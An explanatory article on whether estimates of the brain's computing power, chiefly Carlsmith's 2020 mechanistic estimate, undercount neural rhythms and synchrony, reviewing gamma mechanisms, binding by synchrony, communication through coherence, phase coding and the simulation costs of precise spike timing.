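# Brain rhythms and synchrony in estimates of the brain's computing power

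## What do brain-compute estimates count, and what are brain rhythms?

A brain-compute estimate is a figure for how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. People have made such estimates since at least the 1950s, often to predict when machines might match human abilities. Most multiply the number of connections in the brain by how often those connections are active. A brain rhythm, or neural oscillation, is activity in a neuron or a group of neurons that rises and falls at a roughly regular frequency. Rhythms occur throughout the brain, and some neuroscientists think they are central to how it works. The usual estimates don't count them separately, which raises the question of whether the estimates are too low.

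The main example is the estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He produced it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to use it to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. Understanding his arithmetic requires a little biology.

### The arithmetic

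The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Inputs from other neurons raise or lower that voltage, and if it passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical that nudges the receiving cell's voltage up if the synapse is excitatory or down if it is inhibitory. The synapse's weight is the expected size of that change. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", which is what most estimates count.

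A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it can perform per second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform up to about 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 14 zeros). FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data moves around a machine. Either can be the bottleneck, so Carlsmith assumes there is enough of both. He doesn't assume that the brain does anything like this arithmetic.

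He tries four methods and puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signalling mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The thought behind it is that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can drop the rest of the biology. That gives a sum with three terms, each in FLOP/s:

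Total = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

Standard neuron signalling has two parts of its own. One is synaptic transmission, meaning what a spike does when it arrives. The other is what Carlsmith calls firing decisions, the process by which a neuron's inputs do or don't lead to a spike. For synaptic transmission the calculation runs:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second
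- 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs each = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Spikes use energy, which limits the average firing rate. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second and found that a sustained average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates assumed an average of about 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can exceed.

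The low figure of 1 FLOP per event treats a spike as a single addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure of 100 covers a 2010 proposal by Sarpeshkar that uses 40 FLOPs to model how a spike's effect unfolds over 20 milliseconds, and leaves some margin for complications that are not yet well understood. Both figures assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. The total depends heavily on this assumption. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, before counting the FLOPs in each update.

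People sometimes describe this whole approach as scaling up from the neuron count, which is loose. Synapse events set the budget above, and the number of neurons enters it only through the synapses they form. Neuron count sets the budget for firing decisions, where Carlsmith multiplies 1e11 neurons by the cost of running a model of one neuron. He considers models of very different complexity:

| Model of one neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
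|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple unit of many artificial networks, which passes on positive totals and turns negative ones to zero | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, two short equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane, for a neuron without branches | 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 1e17 |

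Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, but neurons still add substantially to the total because they are updated more often. A synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, which on these averages is once a second at most, while a neuron model normally runs at every time step whether or not the cell fires. With millisecond steps, that makes a thousand updates per neuron per second, or 1e14 per second for the whole brain, which is in the middle of the range for synapse events. The relative size of the two counts can also vary widely between parts of the brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for its part in movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass and possibly a much smaller share of its synapses.

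Carlsmith assigns learning between less than 1 and 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which keeps it within the same range, although he regards it as one of his largest uncertainties. The third term covers slow chemical signals, non-neuronal cells, direct electrical connections and several other mechanisms. His best guess is that these wouldn't add meaningfully to the total. Three terms with these ranges would sum to about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but he leaves the overall range at 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter much.

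Carlsmith counts a machine as matching the brain's task performance if it produces the right outputs for given inputs, whatever its internal process. One of his example tasks is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain internally, so one that gave the right outputs without any oscillations would pass. Under this standard, he estimates how much computing power is enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to studying an existing steel bridge to find out whether 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a new one. Someone could be confident that they would be without knowing whether half as many would also be enough.

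By this standard, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 1e21 is required at under 10%. The upper figure is based partly on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which limits a brain using 20 watts at body temperature to at most about 7e21 bit erasures per second. Carlsmith acknowledges that getting from bit erasures to FLOPs takes further argument. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, Carlsmith (2020) finds the case for budgets below the mechanistic range more compelling than the case for budgets above it, but notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. These are all one person's subjective judgments, and the science is far from settled.

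Earlier estimates vary widely. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the work of the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye, takes 1e9 calculations per second, and scaled that up to 1e14 for the whole brain. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2e16. His 2005 upper bound for simulating a particular personality was 1e19, assuming a thousand calculations each time a spike crosses a synapse. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain in software. Their figures ranged from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 1e43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules, with 1e18 for a network of spiking neurons.

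Many other published estimates multiply synapses by firing rates. Carlsmith points out that they share a method and differ mainly in the counts and rates they use. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because if the method omits something important, all of the estimates do too.

### Rhythm, phase and synchrony

Rhythms are a candidate for what the estimates leave out, partly because they are easy to see. A fine electrode beside a neuron picks up its spikes. An electrode in brain tissue can also record the local field potential, a slower voltage that sums the activity of many nearby cells. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram, or EEG. One neuron's voltage is far too small to show up there, so an EEG wave reflects thousands or millions of similarly oriented cells acting together.

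Researchers sort these waves by frequency, usually into delta (about 1 to 4 cycles per second), theta (about 4 to 10), alpha (8 to 12), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (about 30 to 100). The bands overlap, and their limits vary between authors. Buzsáki and Wang (2012), in *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations*, end gamma at 90 and note that the bands are named by historical convention because most of the mechanisms that should define them are not fully understood.

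Phase is the position within a cycle at a given moment. At 40 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a spike 5 milliseconds after the trough falls a fifth of the way through. Rhythms can also nest, with the strength of gamma often rising and falling with the phase of theta. A theta cycle at 8 per second lasts as long as five gamma cycles at 40 per second.

In the classic account, a gamma rhythm comes from a loop between excitatory neurons called pyramidal cells and inhibitory neurons called interneurons. The most important interneurons are fast-firing ones called basket cells. No single cell has to keep time for the rhythm to appear.

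1. Some pyramidal cells receive enough input to fire.
2. Their spikes excite the basket cells, which fire a few milliseconds later.
3. Each basket cell's axon spreads over the cell bodies of many pyramidal cells, so the inhibition reaches them at nearly the same moment and quiets them.
4. The basket cells, having lost the input that was driving them, go quiet too.
5. The inhibition wears off at a pace that depends on the receptors at those synapses. The pyramidal cells recover more or less together, some of them fire, and the loop starts again.

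The delays in the loop set its frequency. In models, the interneurons trail the pyramidal cells by about 5 milliseconds, or a quarter of a cycle at 50 cycles per second. Recordings from living animals and slices of brain tissue show a similar lag. Experiments also support this account. Genetic changes that weaken the excitation of fast-firing interneurons reduce gamma. In anaesthetised mice, Cardin and colleagues (2009) used light to drive one cell type at a time. Flashes at 40 per second produced gamma when they drove the interneurons but not when they drove the pyramidal cells. At 8 per second, the pyramidal cells rather than the interneurons responded with a rhythm.

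In models and in tissue slices, interneurons that inhibit one another can also generate gamma without the full loop, given enough drive. It's less clear which mechanism dominates in the living brain. Evidence for the loop comes from mice, where disconnecting many of the links between interneurons had little effect on gamma in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But gamma is also prominent in some structures that lack dense local connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells. Buzsáki and Wang suggest that the two mechanisms may work together.

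Gamma would make a poor clock. It comes in short bursts, its frequency drifts, and the neurons taking part typically fire at irregular intervals. A neuron that fires once a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, would be silent in 39 of every 40 cycles of a sustained 40 Hz rhythm. The chance of firing rises and falls across the population, so a group of neurons can oscillate at 40 Hz even if none of them fires at that rate.

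Synchrony, as distinct from rhythm, means that neurons fire within a few milliseconds of each other more often than they would by chance. The loop produces rhythm and synchrony together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur alone. A sudden flash of light can make many visual neurons fire at once, and if the flashes come at irregular intervals, there is synchrony without rhythm. Interneurons that each fire rhythmically will drift out of synchrony if they receive unequal drive, because they then fire at different frequencies. Two brain areas can also have gamma rhythms that strengthen and weaken together with no fixed alignment between their cycles.

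More spiking can raise the electrical power recorded in the gamma band even when the spiking isn't rhythmic, so Buzsáki and Wang want statistical evidence of periodicity before calling a rise in gamma power an oscillation.

Whether rhythms and synchrony do computational work is often confused with whether modelling that work would take more operations than the estimates already allow. Wolf Singer and György Buzsáki have argued that rhythms and synchrony do such work, though they could instead be by-products of circuits that compute in some other way. Even if they do the work, modelling it may not take more operations. The gamma loop consists of neurons, synapses and delays, so a simulation that already had those parts might produce the rhythm without extra operations, however much the brain relied on it. If the work depended on very exact spike times, though, the simulation might need shorter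 time steps, and therefore more operations. Carlsmith draws the same distinction for the mechanisms in his third term, which include the electrical connections that help neurons to synchronise. He grants that some of these mechanisms matter to what the brain can do, but doubts that they add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning.

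## Do rhythms and synchrony carry information in the brain?

György Buzsáki made the general case for rhythms in his 2006 book *Rhythms of the Brain*. When a group of neurons oscillates, they fire more easily at some points in the cycle than at others, so their spikes bunch into packets with quieter gaps between them. Buzsáki thinks the brain uses these packets as units and strings them into sequences. In *Neural syntax* (Buzsáki, 2010), the units are cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together briefly and that many neuroscientists believe underlie memory and reasoning. Nobody understands well how assemblies form, disband and follow one another, but nested rhythms might mark where one ends and the next begins.

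The premise about excitability is old and fairly well supported. In 1933 Bishop stimulated a rabbit's optic nerve at regular intervals and found that the size of the cortex's response rose and fell rhythmically. *Brain rhythms in cognition* (Keitel, Keitel and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by more than 30 researchers, cites later experiments in which the phase of a rhythm predicted how sensitive people were to sights and sounds. Neurons' excitability could vary in this way without the brain using the variation, but three narrower hypotheses propose a use for it.

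Buzsáki's case doesn't depend on all three. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (Besosa, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes his view that rhythms result from the size of circuits and the time signals take to cross them. In this view, slow rhythms recruit large networks, fast ones stay local, and the slow ones modulate the fast ones. He rejects the idea that each frequency band is a separate channel with its own job. The neuroscientist Earl Miller and two colleagues at MIT's Picower Institute go further. They propose that waves travelling across the cortex add and subtract where they meet, and that this is itself a form of analog computation. Miller acknowledges that direct evidence of those computations is still to come.

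### Binding by synchrony

Neurons in the early stages of vision each respond to a small patch of the scene and to simple features such as an edge or a colour. When several objects are in view, the brain has to keep track of which features belong to the same object. In an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt, people who glimpsed a blue T and a brown R sometimes mistakenly reported a brown T. The brain can't solve this problem by reserving one neuron for every possible combination of features, because there are far more combinations than neurons.

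In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a neuron's firing rate indicates how well its preferred feature matches the scene, while the timing of its spikes indicates which object the feature belongs to. Neurons responding to one object would fire in step with each other and out of step with neurons responding to another. A neuron could then switch groups from one moment to the next.

Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and two colleagues made the idea famous with an experiment in 1989. They recorded from pairs of sites in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while bars of light moved across the patches of the visual field that each site responded to. At sites about 7 millimetres apart, the correlation between spikes was strongest when one long bar crossed both patches, weaker when two separate bars crossed them in the same direction, and weakest when the two bars moved in opposite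 directions. The neurons fired in a gamma rhythm, with no lag between the sites on average. So the timing of spikes at two distant sites seemed to depend on whether they were responding to the same thing.

Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, doubted both the evidence and the theory. They pointed out that the 1989 paper reported the 7-millimetre comparison in only two cases, out of far more recordings. A long bar also stimulates the neurons in the gap, and those neurons could link the two ends without any binding. Singer's laboratory and a few others found oscillating responses in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found them at 2% to 5% of sites. The cats were also unconscious, so they couldn't report what they saw.

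Their theoretical objections don't depend on any one experiment and are harder to answer. Synchrony could mark which features belong together, but some other process would first have to work that out, and the hypothesis doesn't specify one. Some neuron would also have to detect the synchrony, and a neuron that responds only when a particular set of inputs fires together is close to the specialised neuron that the hypothesis was meant to make unnecessary.

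Spikes also coincide by chance. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. Once one spike arrives, the probability that three more follow within 5 milliseconds is about 1.4%. A detector that needed four spikes in 5 milliseconds would therefore go off by accident only about once a second, which is tolerable. But real cortical neurons have 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, and Shadlen and Movshon estimate that in active cortex these neurons receive several hundred excitatory spikes for each one they fire. In a window of 5 to 10 milliseconds, practically every spike coincides with others.

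A window of a millisecond or less would make coincidences rarer, so the precision of the synchrony matters. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, a later paper arguing for binding by synchrony, describes the original findings as precise to the millisecond, but Shadlen and Movshon put the window in the experimental reports at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and sometimes 50 or more. *Recurrent dynamics* also argues that synchrony would be a better code than firing rate because downstream neurons could detect it faster, it wouldn't vary with the strength of the response, and it would keep several groups distinct at once.

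Singer and his colleagues answered the objection about anaesthesia by recording from awake monkeys. Neurons in the motion-sensitive area MT were more strongly correlated when one bar drove both recording sites than when two differently oriented bars did. To relate synchrony more closely to perception, they also showed different images to the two eyes of cats with a squint, and found stronger synchrony for the eye whose image should have dominated. But they measured dominance in separate sessions and under different viewing conditions, so the link between synchrony and what the cats saw during the recordings is an inference.

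Better tests used monkeys that had to report a grouping. In *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse, 2004), monkeys looked at a point, mentally traced the curve connected to it, and moved their eyes to the far end while ignoring a second curve. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) recounts that gamma synchrony didn't occur. The neurons showed weak correlations spread over about 100 milliseconds, with coefficients around 0.01, that were no stronger for points on the same curve than for points on different curves. One monkey showed no synchrony at all. In area MT, *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) found that grouping had little effect on synchrony between spikes. Grouping could raise gamma synchrony in field potentials, but the increase was small compared with the variation between recording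 sites.

Firing rate did change in the curve-tracing task. Neurons responding to the target curve fired more than those responding to the distractor, and the increase started near the beginning of the curve and spread along it. Roelfsema concludes that a shared rise in firing rate does the binding and corresponds to attention spreading over an object. Firing rate could bind only one group of neurons at a time on this account, whereas synchrony could bind several. People given several curves to trace do seem to trace them one by one, which favours firing rate. However, high-contrast objects also raise firing rates. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some neurons and barely affects others, so comparing them could distinguish the effects of attention from those of contrast.

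*Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use* (2010) also objects that gamma can bind the features of a stimulus only if the neurons coding them share a gamma frequency, and they often don't. Higher contrast produces faster gamma, so if an object were bright in one place and dim in another, the neurons responding to it would oscillate at different frequencies and drift out of step.

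Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, turn this objection into a prediction. Coupled oscillators can synchronise despite different natural frequencies if the connection between them is strong enough. In the simplest model of two oscillators, the phase difference φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies and K is the strength of the coupling. The phase difference can settle at a fixed value only if Δω is no larger than K, since sin φ never exceeds 1. In visual cortex, differences in contrast should increase Δω, and distance should reduce K. If synchrony groups the parts of an image, then grouping should get harder as contrast becomes more uneven and as the parts move further apart.

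Karimian and colleagues showed eight people textures made of small striped rings and asked them whether a hidden rectangle was upright or on its side. The rectangle had the same average contrast as the background but less variation from ring to ring. They tested all 25 combinations of five levels of contrast variation and five spacings, with 750 trials in each session. An increase of one standard deviation in contrast variation cut the odds of a correct answer by about 44%, and the same increase in spacing cut them by 23%. They also ran the images through an oscillator model of visual cortex, with coupling values estimated from separate recordings. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's synchrony multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.19.

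This is a good reply to the frequency objection, but it is weaker evidence that synchrony does the grouping. The experiment didn't record neurons, so all of the synchrony was in the model. Many other mechanisms would also do worse on uneven, widely spaced textures. Karimian and colleagues tested one alternative, the difference in firing rate between figure and background, and it predicted accuracy less well. However, they used each oscillator's frequency as a stand-in for firing rate, which isn't the attention-driven increase in firing that Roelfsema has in mind. On balance, the recordings from monkeys count heavily against synchrony as the general mechanism of binding, though it might still help with grouping over short distances.

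### Communication through coherence

Pascal Fries proposes that rhythms control which signals between brain areas matter at a given moment. A neuron in one area may receive input from many others, and which of these inputs matter can change within a fraction of a second, much faster than the brain could rewire itself.

In this mechanism, a receiving group of neurons responds readily in one part of its gamma cycle and poorly in another, when inhibition is strong. A sending group that also oscillates delivers its spikes in bursts. If the two rhythms are suitably aligned, allowing for travel time, each burst arrives while the receivers are responsive. If the alignment is off by half a cycle, which is 12.5 milliseconds at 40 cycles per second, each burst arrives when inhibition is strong and has little effect. If two senders competed, the receivers would respond mainly to the one whose rhythm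 aligned with theirs. A regular rhythm matters because it makes the next responsive period predictable.

Much of the support comes from studies of attention. Several have found that coherence between visual areas, a measure of how consistently two signals keep the same phase relationship, is higher when an animal attends to a stimulus. Greenwood and Ward (2024), in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, describe how the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, might control this coherence. It sends alpha rhythms to the cortex, which could organise gamma rhythms there. In an illustrative run of their earlier model, coherence between two simulated areas was 0.64 when the alpha inputs had the right offset and 0.51 when they were half a cycle away from it. The second area's peak response to a new signal, relative to the first's, fell from 24.5 to about 15. The model shows that the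 mechanism could work, but limits found in their newer simulations led them to suggest that another mechanism may operate alongside it or replace it.

In *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity*, Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) argue for that other mechanism, in which communication causes coherence rather than the reverse. A field potential largely reflects the currents at synapses. If a rhythmic area sends spikes to another area, those spikes produce rhythmic currents there, and an electrode in the second area picks them up. The two field potentials will then be coherent even if the receiving neurons aren't oscillating.

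In a simplified version of the model, suppose the receiver's field potential is its own unrelated activity, with power N at some frequency, plus a copy of the sender's signal, which arrives with power S. The squared coherence between the two areas is S / (S + N). If the incoming signal has a quarter of the power of the local activity, the squared coherence is 0.2 and the coherence is about 0.45, even though the calculation doesn't involve two oscillators aligning. Stronger connections and a stronger rhythm in the sender both raise S, and therefore coherence. In the full model, coherence also depends on how closely the sender's field potential tracks the signal it sends out.

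In the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, field potentials in two areas were coherent at around 20 cycles per second, but the receiving area had no significant rhythm of its own at that frequency and its spikes weren't locked to the phase. Their simulations and optogenetic experiments, which use light to control neurons, also suggested that incoming synaptic signals were the main source of coherence. *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck, 2023) extends the challenge to attention, where the case for Fries's hypothesis is strongest.

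Timing is also a problem. Roelfsema cites recordings in which spikes in the second visual area, V2, came about 3 milliseconds after those in the first. Fries's hypothesis allows for a fixed lag, because it requires suitable alignment rather than simultaneity. But if each further stage added the same delay, spikes four stages on would be about half a gamma cycle late, and signals that took routes of different lengths would arrive at different phases.

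As a compromise, Greenwood and Ward suggest that coherence could be a by-product of ordinary communication between areas but still help to route signals that an animal is attending to. Schneider and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't manipulate attention, and nothing yet rules it out. Coherence between areas is real and changes with behaviour, but both observations fit whether coherence helps areas communicate or results from their communication.

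### Phase coding

The best-known example of phase coding comes from the hippocampus. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. In 1993 John O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported that as a rat runs through a cell's preferred area, the cell's spikes come earlier in each successive theta cycle. A cell may fire at similar rates as the rat enters and leaves the area, so a spike count alone can be ambiguous. The phase differs between entering and leaving, so it could resolve the ambiguity.

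The same shift can make place cells fire in order. If several cells have overlapping areas along a track, those whose areas the rat entered first tend to fire earlier in the theta cycle. A single cycle, which lasts about an eighth of a second, then contains a compressed version of a path that takes the rat much longer to run. This is close to what Buzsáki means by packets and sequences.

If a receiver can distinguish *n* positions in a cycle, the phase of one spike carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Shadlen and Movshon note that a 25-millisecond gamma cycle has room for only a handful of positions if timing is precise to 5 or 10 milliseconds. That is 2.5 to 5 positions, or about 1.3 to 2.3 bits. At the same precision, a 125-millisecond theta cycle would allow 12.5 to 25 positions, or about 3.6 to 4.6 bits. These are upper limits on what phase could add to the spike count. Noise reduces the amount,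 as does any overlap between the information in the phase and the information in the count.

Measurements in the cortex suggest a smaller benefit. In work that Roelfsema discusses, Siegel and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys holding two items in memory. They could decode the items about 7% more accurately at the best phase of the rhythm than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 milliseconds apart. Yet at every phase they could decode both items with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy, so ignoring phase would have lost little accuracy. This result doesn't apply directly to place cells, which use a slower rhythm and have a much clearer relationship between phase and what the cell represents.

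### Causal evidence

Nearly all the evidence for the three functions is correlational. Researchers record a rhythm and find that it varies with what an animal sees, attends to or does. To test for causation, they would change the timing of spikes without changing their number, and then check whether behaviour changes.

Histed and Maunsell used light to activate neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, with either a strong pulse lasting 3 milliseconds or a weaker one lasting 100. Both pulses produced about the same number of spikes, but the short one synchronised them tightly and the long one spread them out. The mice detected both equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference either. This counts against the premise, shared by binding by synchrony and communication through coherence, that synchronised spikes have more effect on the neurons they reach. However,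 the mice only had to detect the stimulation, not group features or choose between competing signals, and stimulating neurons directly with light doesn't activate them the way an image does.

The main causal experiment on the rival account of binding is also not decisive. Kirchberger and colleagues silenced the visual cortex of mice just after its first response to an image. The mice could still detect a striped pattern on a plain grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured one, so the later activity is necessary for separating figure from background. But silencing it removes any synchrony along with the extra spikes, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

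For communication between areas, Keitel and colleagues cite studies suggesting that rhythmic magnetic or electrical stimulation, applied at two sites on people's brains, can change the synchrony between distant regions. Greenwood and Ward cite an experiment in which inactivating part of the pulvinar showed that its input helps to synchronise two cortical areas. These studies identify causes of synchrony, but they do not establish that synchrony itself, rather than another effect of the intervention, lets the areas communicate. Greenwood and Ward say that definitive causal evidence for Fries's hypothesis is still lacking.

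Of the three hypotheses, binding by synchrony has the most direct evidence against it. Communication through coherence is unresolved, and a rival hypothesis explains many of the same recordings. Phase coding has the strongest observational support, at least in the hippocampus, but a consistent relationship between phase and position doesn't prove that other neurons use the phase. Ichim, Barzan and colleagues (2024), in *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, see mounting evidence that gamma is more than a by-product, but they think there is still no definitive answer about its causal role in perception and behaviour.

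## Does a count of spikes and synapses already include them?

All three hypotheses concern when spikes arrive and how ready the receiving neuron is to respond at that moment. A simulation that tracks every spike, every synapse and every neuron's voltage already computes both. If communication through coherence is right, for example, a badly timed burst arrives while the receiving neuron is inhibited. The simulation already computes that inhibition, so it doesn't need another operation to check the phase.

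The main reason to doubt that the estimates leave out rhythms is that a count of spikes and synapses may already include them. If rhythms arise from spikes and synapses, a model that reproduces the spikes and synapses also reproduces the rhythms, and a separate entry for rhythms would count the same events twice. But this argument applies only to rhythms whose causes are in the model, and only if the model gets the timing right.

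### Rhythms that nobody programmed

When Eugene Izhikevich introduced his spiking model in 2003, he connected 1,000 model neurons with random strengths, gave them random input, and advanced the simulation a millisecond at a time. Rhythms of about 10 and 40 cycles per second came and went, although the program specified neither frequency. Running these neurons in real time takes about 1.3e7 FLOP/s, at 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, plus roughly one addition each time a spike crosses one of the million synapses.

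In 2005 Izhikevich ran a much larger simulation, with about 1e11 neurons and almost 1e15 synapses, and alpha and gamma rhythms appeared too. One second of simulated activity took 50 days on 27 processors. Carlsmith cites Izhikevich's estimate that running it in real time would take about a million processors at 384 GHz, or roughly 4e17 clock cycles per second. That is above the 1e13 to 1e17 range, but a clock cycle isn't a FLOP, and much of the work may have been bookkeeping. The program regenerated the wiring at every time step because Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights.

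The rhythms served no function in either simulation. A better test is a real circuit that functions by producing a rhythm. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythmic firing that controls the stomach muscles. Eve Marder and her collaborators reproduced these rhythms with Hodgkin–Huxley-type models that leave out the neurons' branches. At about 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the whole circuit would take about 3e7 FLOP/s.

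The rhythm doesn't seem to need finely tuned parameters either. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave similar patterns. However, Marder told Carlsmith that the real circuit moves smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models can't do. Carlsmith suspects that a program could produce the rhythm's sequence alone without modelling neurons. Such a program would meet his task-performance standard and presumably need much less computation.

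### Expert opinion

Carlsmith mentions oscillation when he discusses gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells. He lists several reasons why neuroscientists may pay less attention to them than to chemical synapses. One is that people think of gap junctions as supporting synchronisation or global oscillation "that does not imply complex information-processing". He attributes this reason to Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

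Marblestone's own remark was more tentative. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he said that people often think gap junctions support some kind of oscillation or coherent behaviour that might not require much computation. He found it an interesting question whether they could also create more computationally demanding interactions between parts of neurons. So the passage rests on one expert's description of a common view, which is weak evidence about rhythms in general. The emergence argument is better evidence and doesn't depend on it.

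The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more general argument to Carlsmith, that global signals may be very important to how a model works but don't add much computation. A program can calculate a signal once and apply it to every neuron that receives it. Zador was talking mainly about neuromodulation, in which chemicals alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. His argument applies fairly well to a slow rhythm shared by a large area, but less well to gamma, which can come in short local bursts with different frequencies in different places.

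### Models that keep only firing rates

The emergence argument fails for a model that leaves out the spikes. Many models replace a neuron's spikes with its average firing rate over some interval, which removes any variation within the interval. Averaging over 100 milliseconds removes a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, because the interval covers four of its cycles. Averaging over 20 milliseconds would preserve an 8 Hz theta rhythm but lose most of the gamma. Hochberg and colleagues (2012) used intervals of these two lengths in a neural prosthesis, so coarse rates carry enough information for some practical purposes.

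Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are sufficient in many contexts, but not all. One argument for rates is that a neuron's spikes come at different times when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. If rates vary less than spike times, they are better suited to carrying information.

In a simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman (2007), changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts spikes, so they presumably don't depend on the exact time of each one.

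Neither argument rules out timing relative to a rhythm. If a neuron always fired at the same phase of a rhythm, but the rhythm was at a different phase each time the stimulus appeared, the neuron's spikes would look randomly timed when measured from the stimulus. Some circuits are also extremely precise, such as the owl's auditory system, where neurons change their firing in response to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds.

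Preserving spike timing would raise the bottom of the range more than the top. The low figure for firing decisions, 1e13 FLOP/s, assumes one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds. At 40 Hz, that is 2.5 updates per cycle, too few to place a spike precisely within the cycle. Updating every millisecond would take 1e14 FLOP/s. Marblestone doubted that rate models would save much compared with an estimate of 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which was his best guess.

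The low figure for synapses has a similar problem. It treats each spike as an instant jump in voltage, whereas the gamma loop depends on how long inhibition takes to wear off. Marblestone thought it mattered that incoming spikes coincide and add up properly, but he expected that a model could simplify or omit the exact shape of each response. One simplification is to keep a single decaying total per neuron for each type of receptor, and add each spike's weight to it. For each type of receptor, the decay takes one multiplication per neuron per millisecond, or 1e14 FLOP/s across the brain.

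### Smaller time steps

Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the rate of spikes through synapses. At one FLOP per update, this alone would reach or exceed the top of the range.

Rhythms don't seem to require updating every synapse between spikes. If a synapse's weight stays fixed between spikes, there is nothing to update, and if its effect on the neuron simply decays, that decay can be applied to the neuron's total input. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) built a cortical simulator that updates neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrive. They still estimated that a real-time simulation of the human brain would need more than 1e18 FLOP/s, so this method doesn't guarantee a low total. Learning could require updates between spikes if it depended on several variables that interact continuously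 inside each synapse, but it would require them with or without rhythms.

Synchrony is a harder problem when simulating the neurons themselves. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that standard numerical methods need very small time steps to reproduce synchrony correctly in large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons, which are simple models that add up their input, fire at a threshold and reset. A standard method registers spikes only at the end of a step, so it treats all neurons that crossed the threshold during that step as if they had fired together, and it resets them slightly late. These small errors matter because synchrony depends on small differences in timing.

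Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example of the step such simulations can require. At 5 FLOPs per step, the cost for the whole brain is:

1e11 neurons × 1e6 steps per second × 5 FLOPs = 5e17 FLOP/s

This is five times the top of his range, and a more complex neuron model would cost more.

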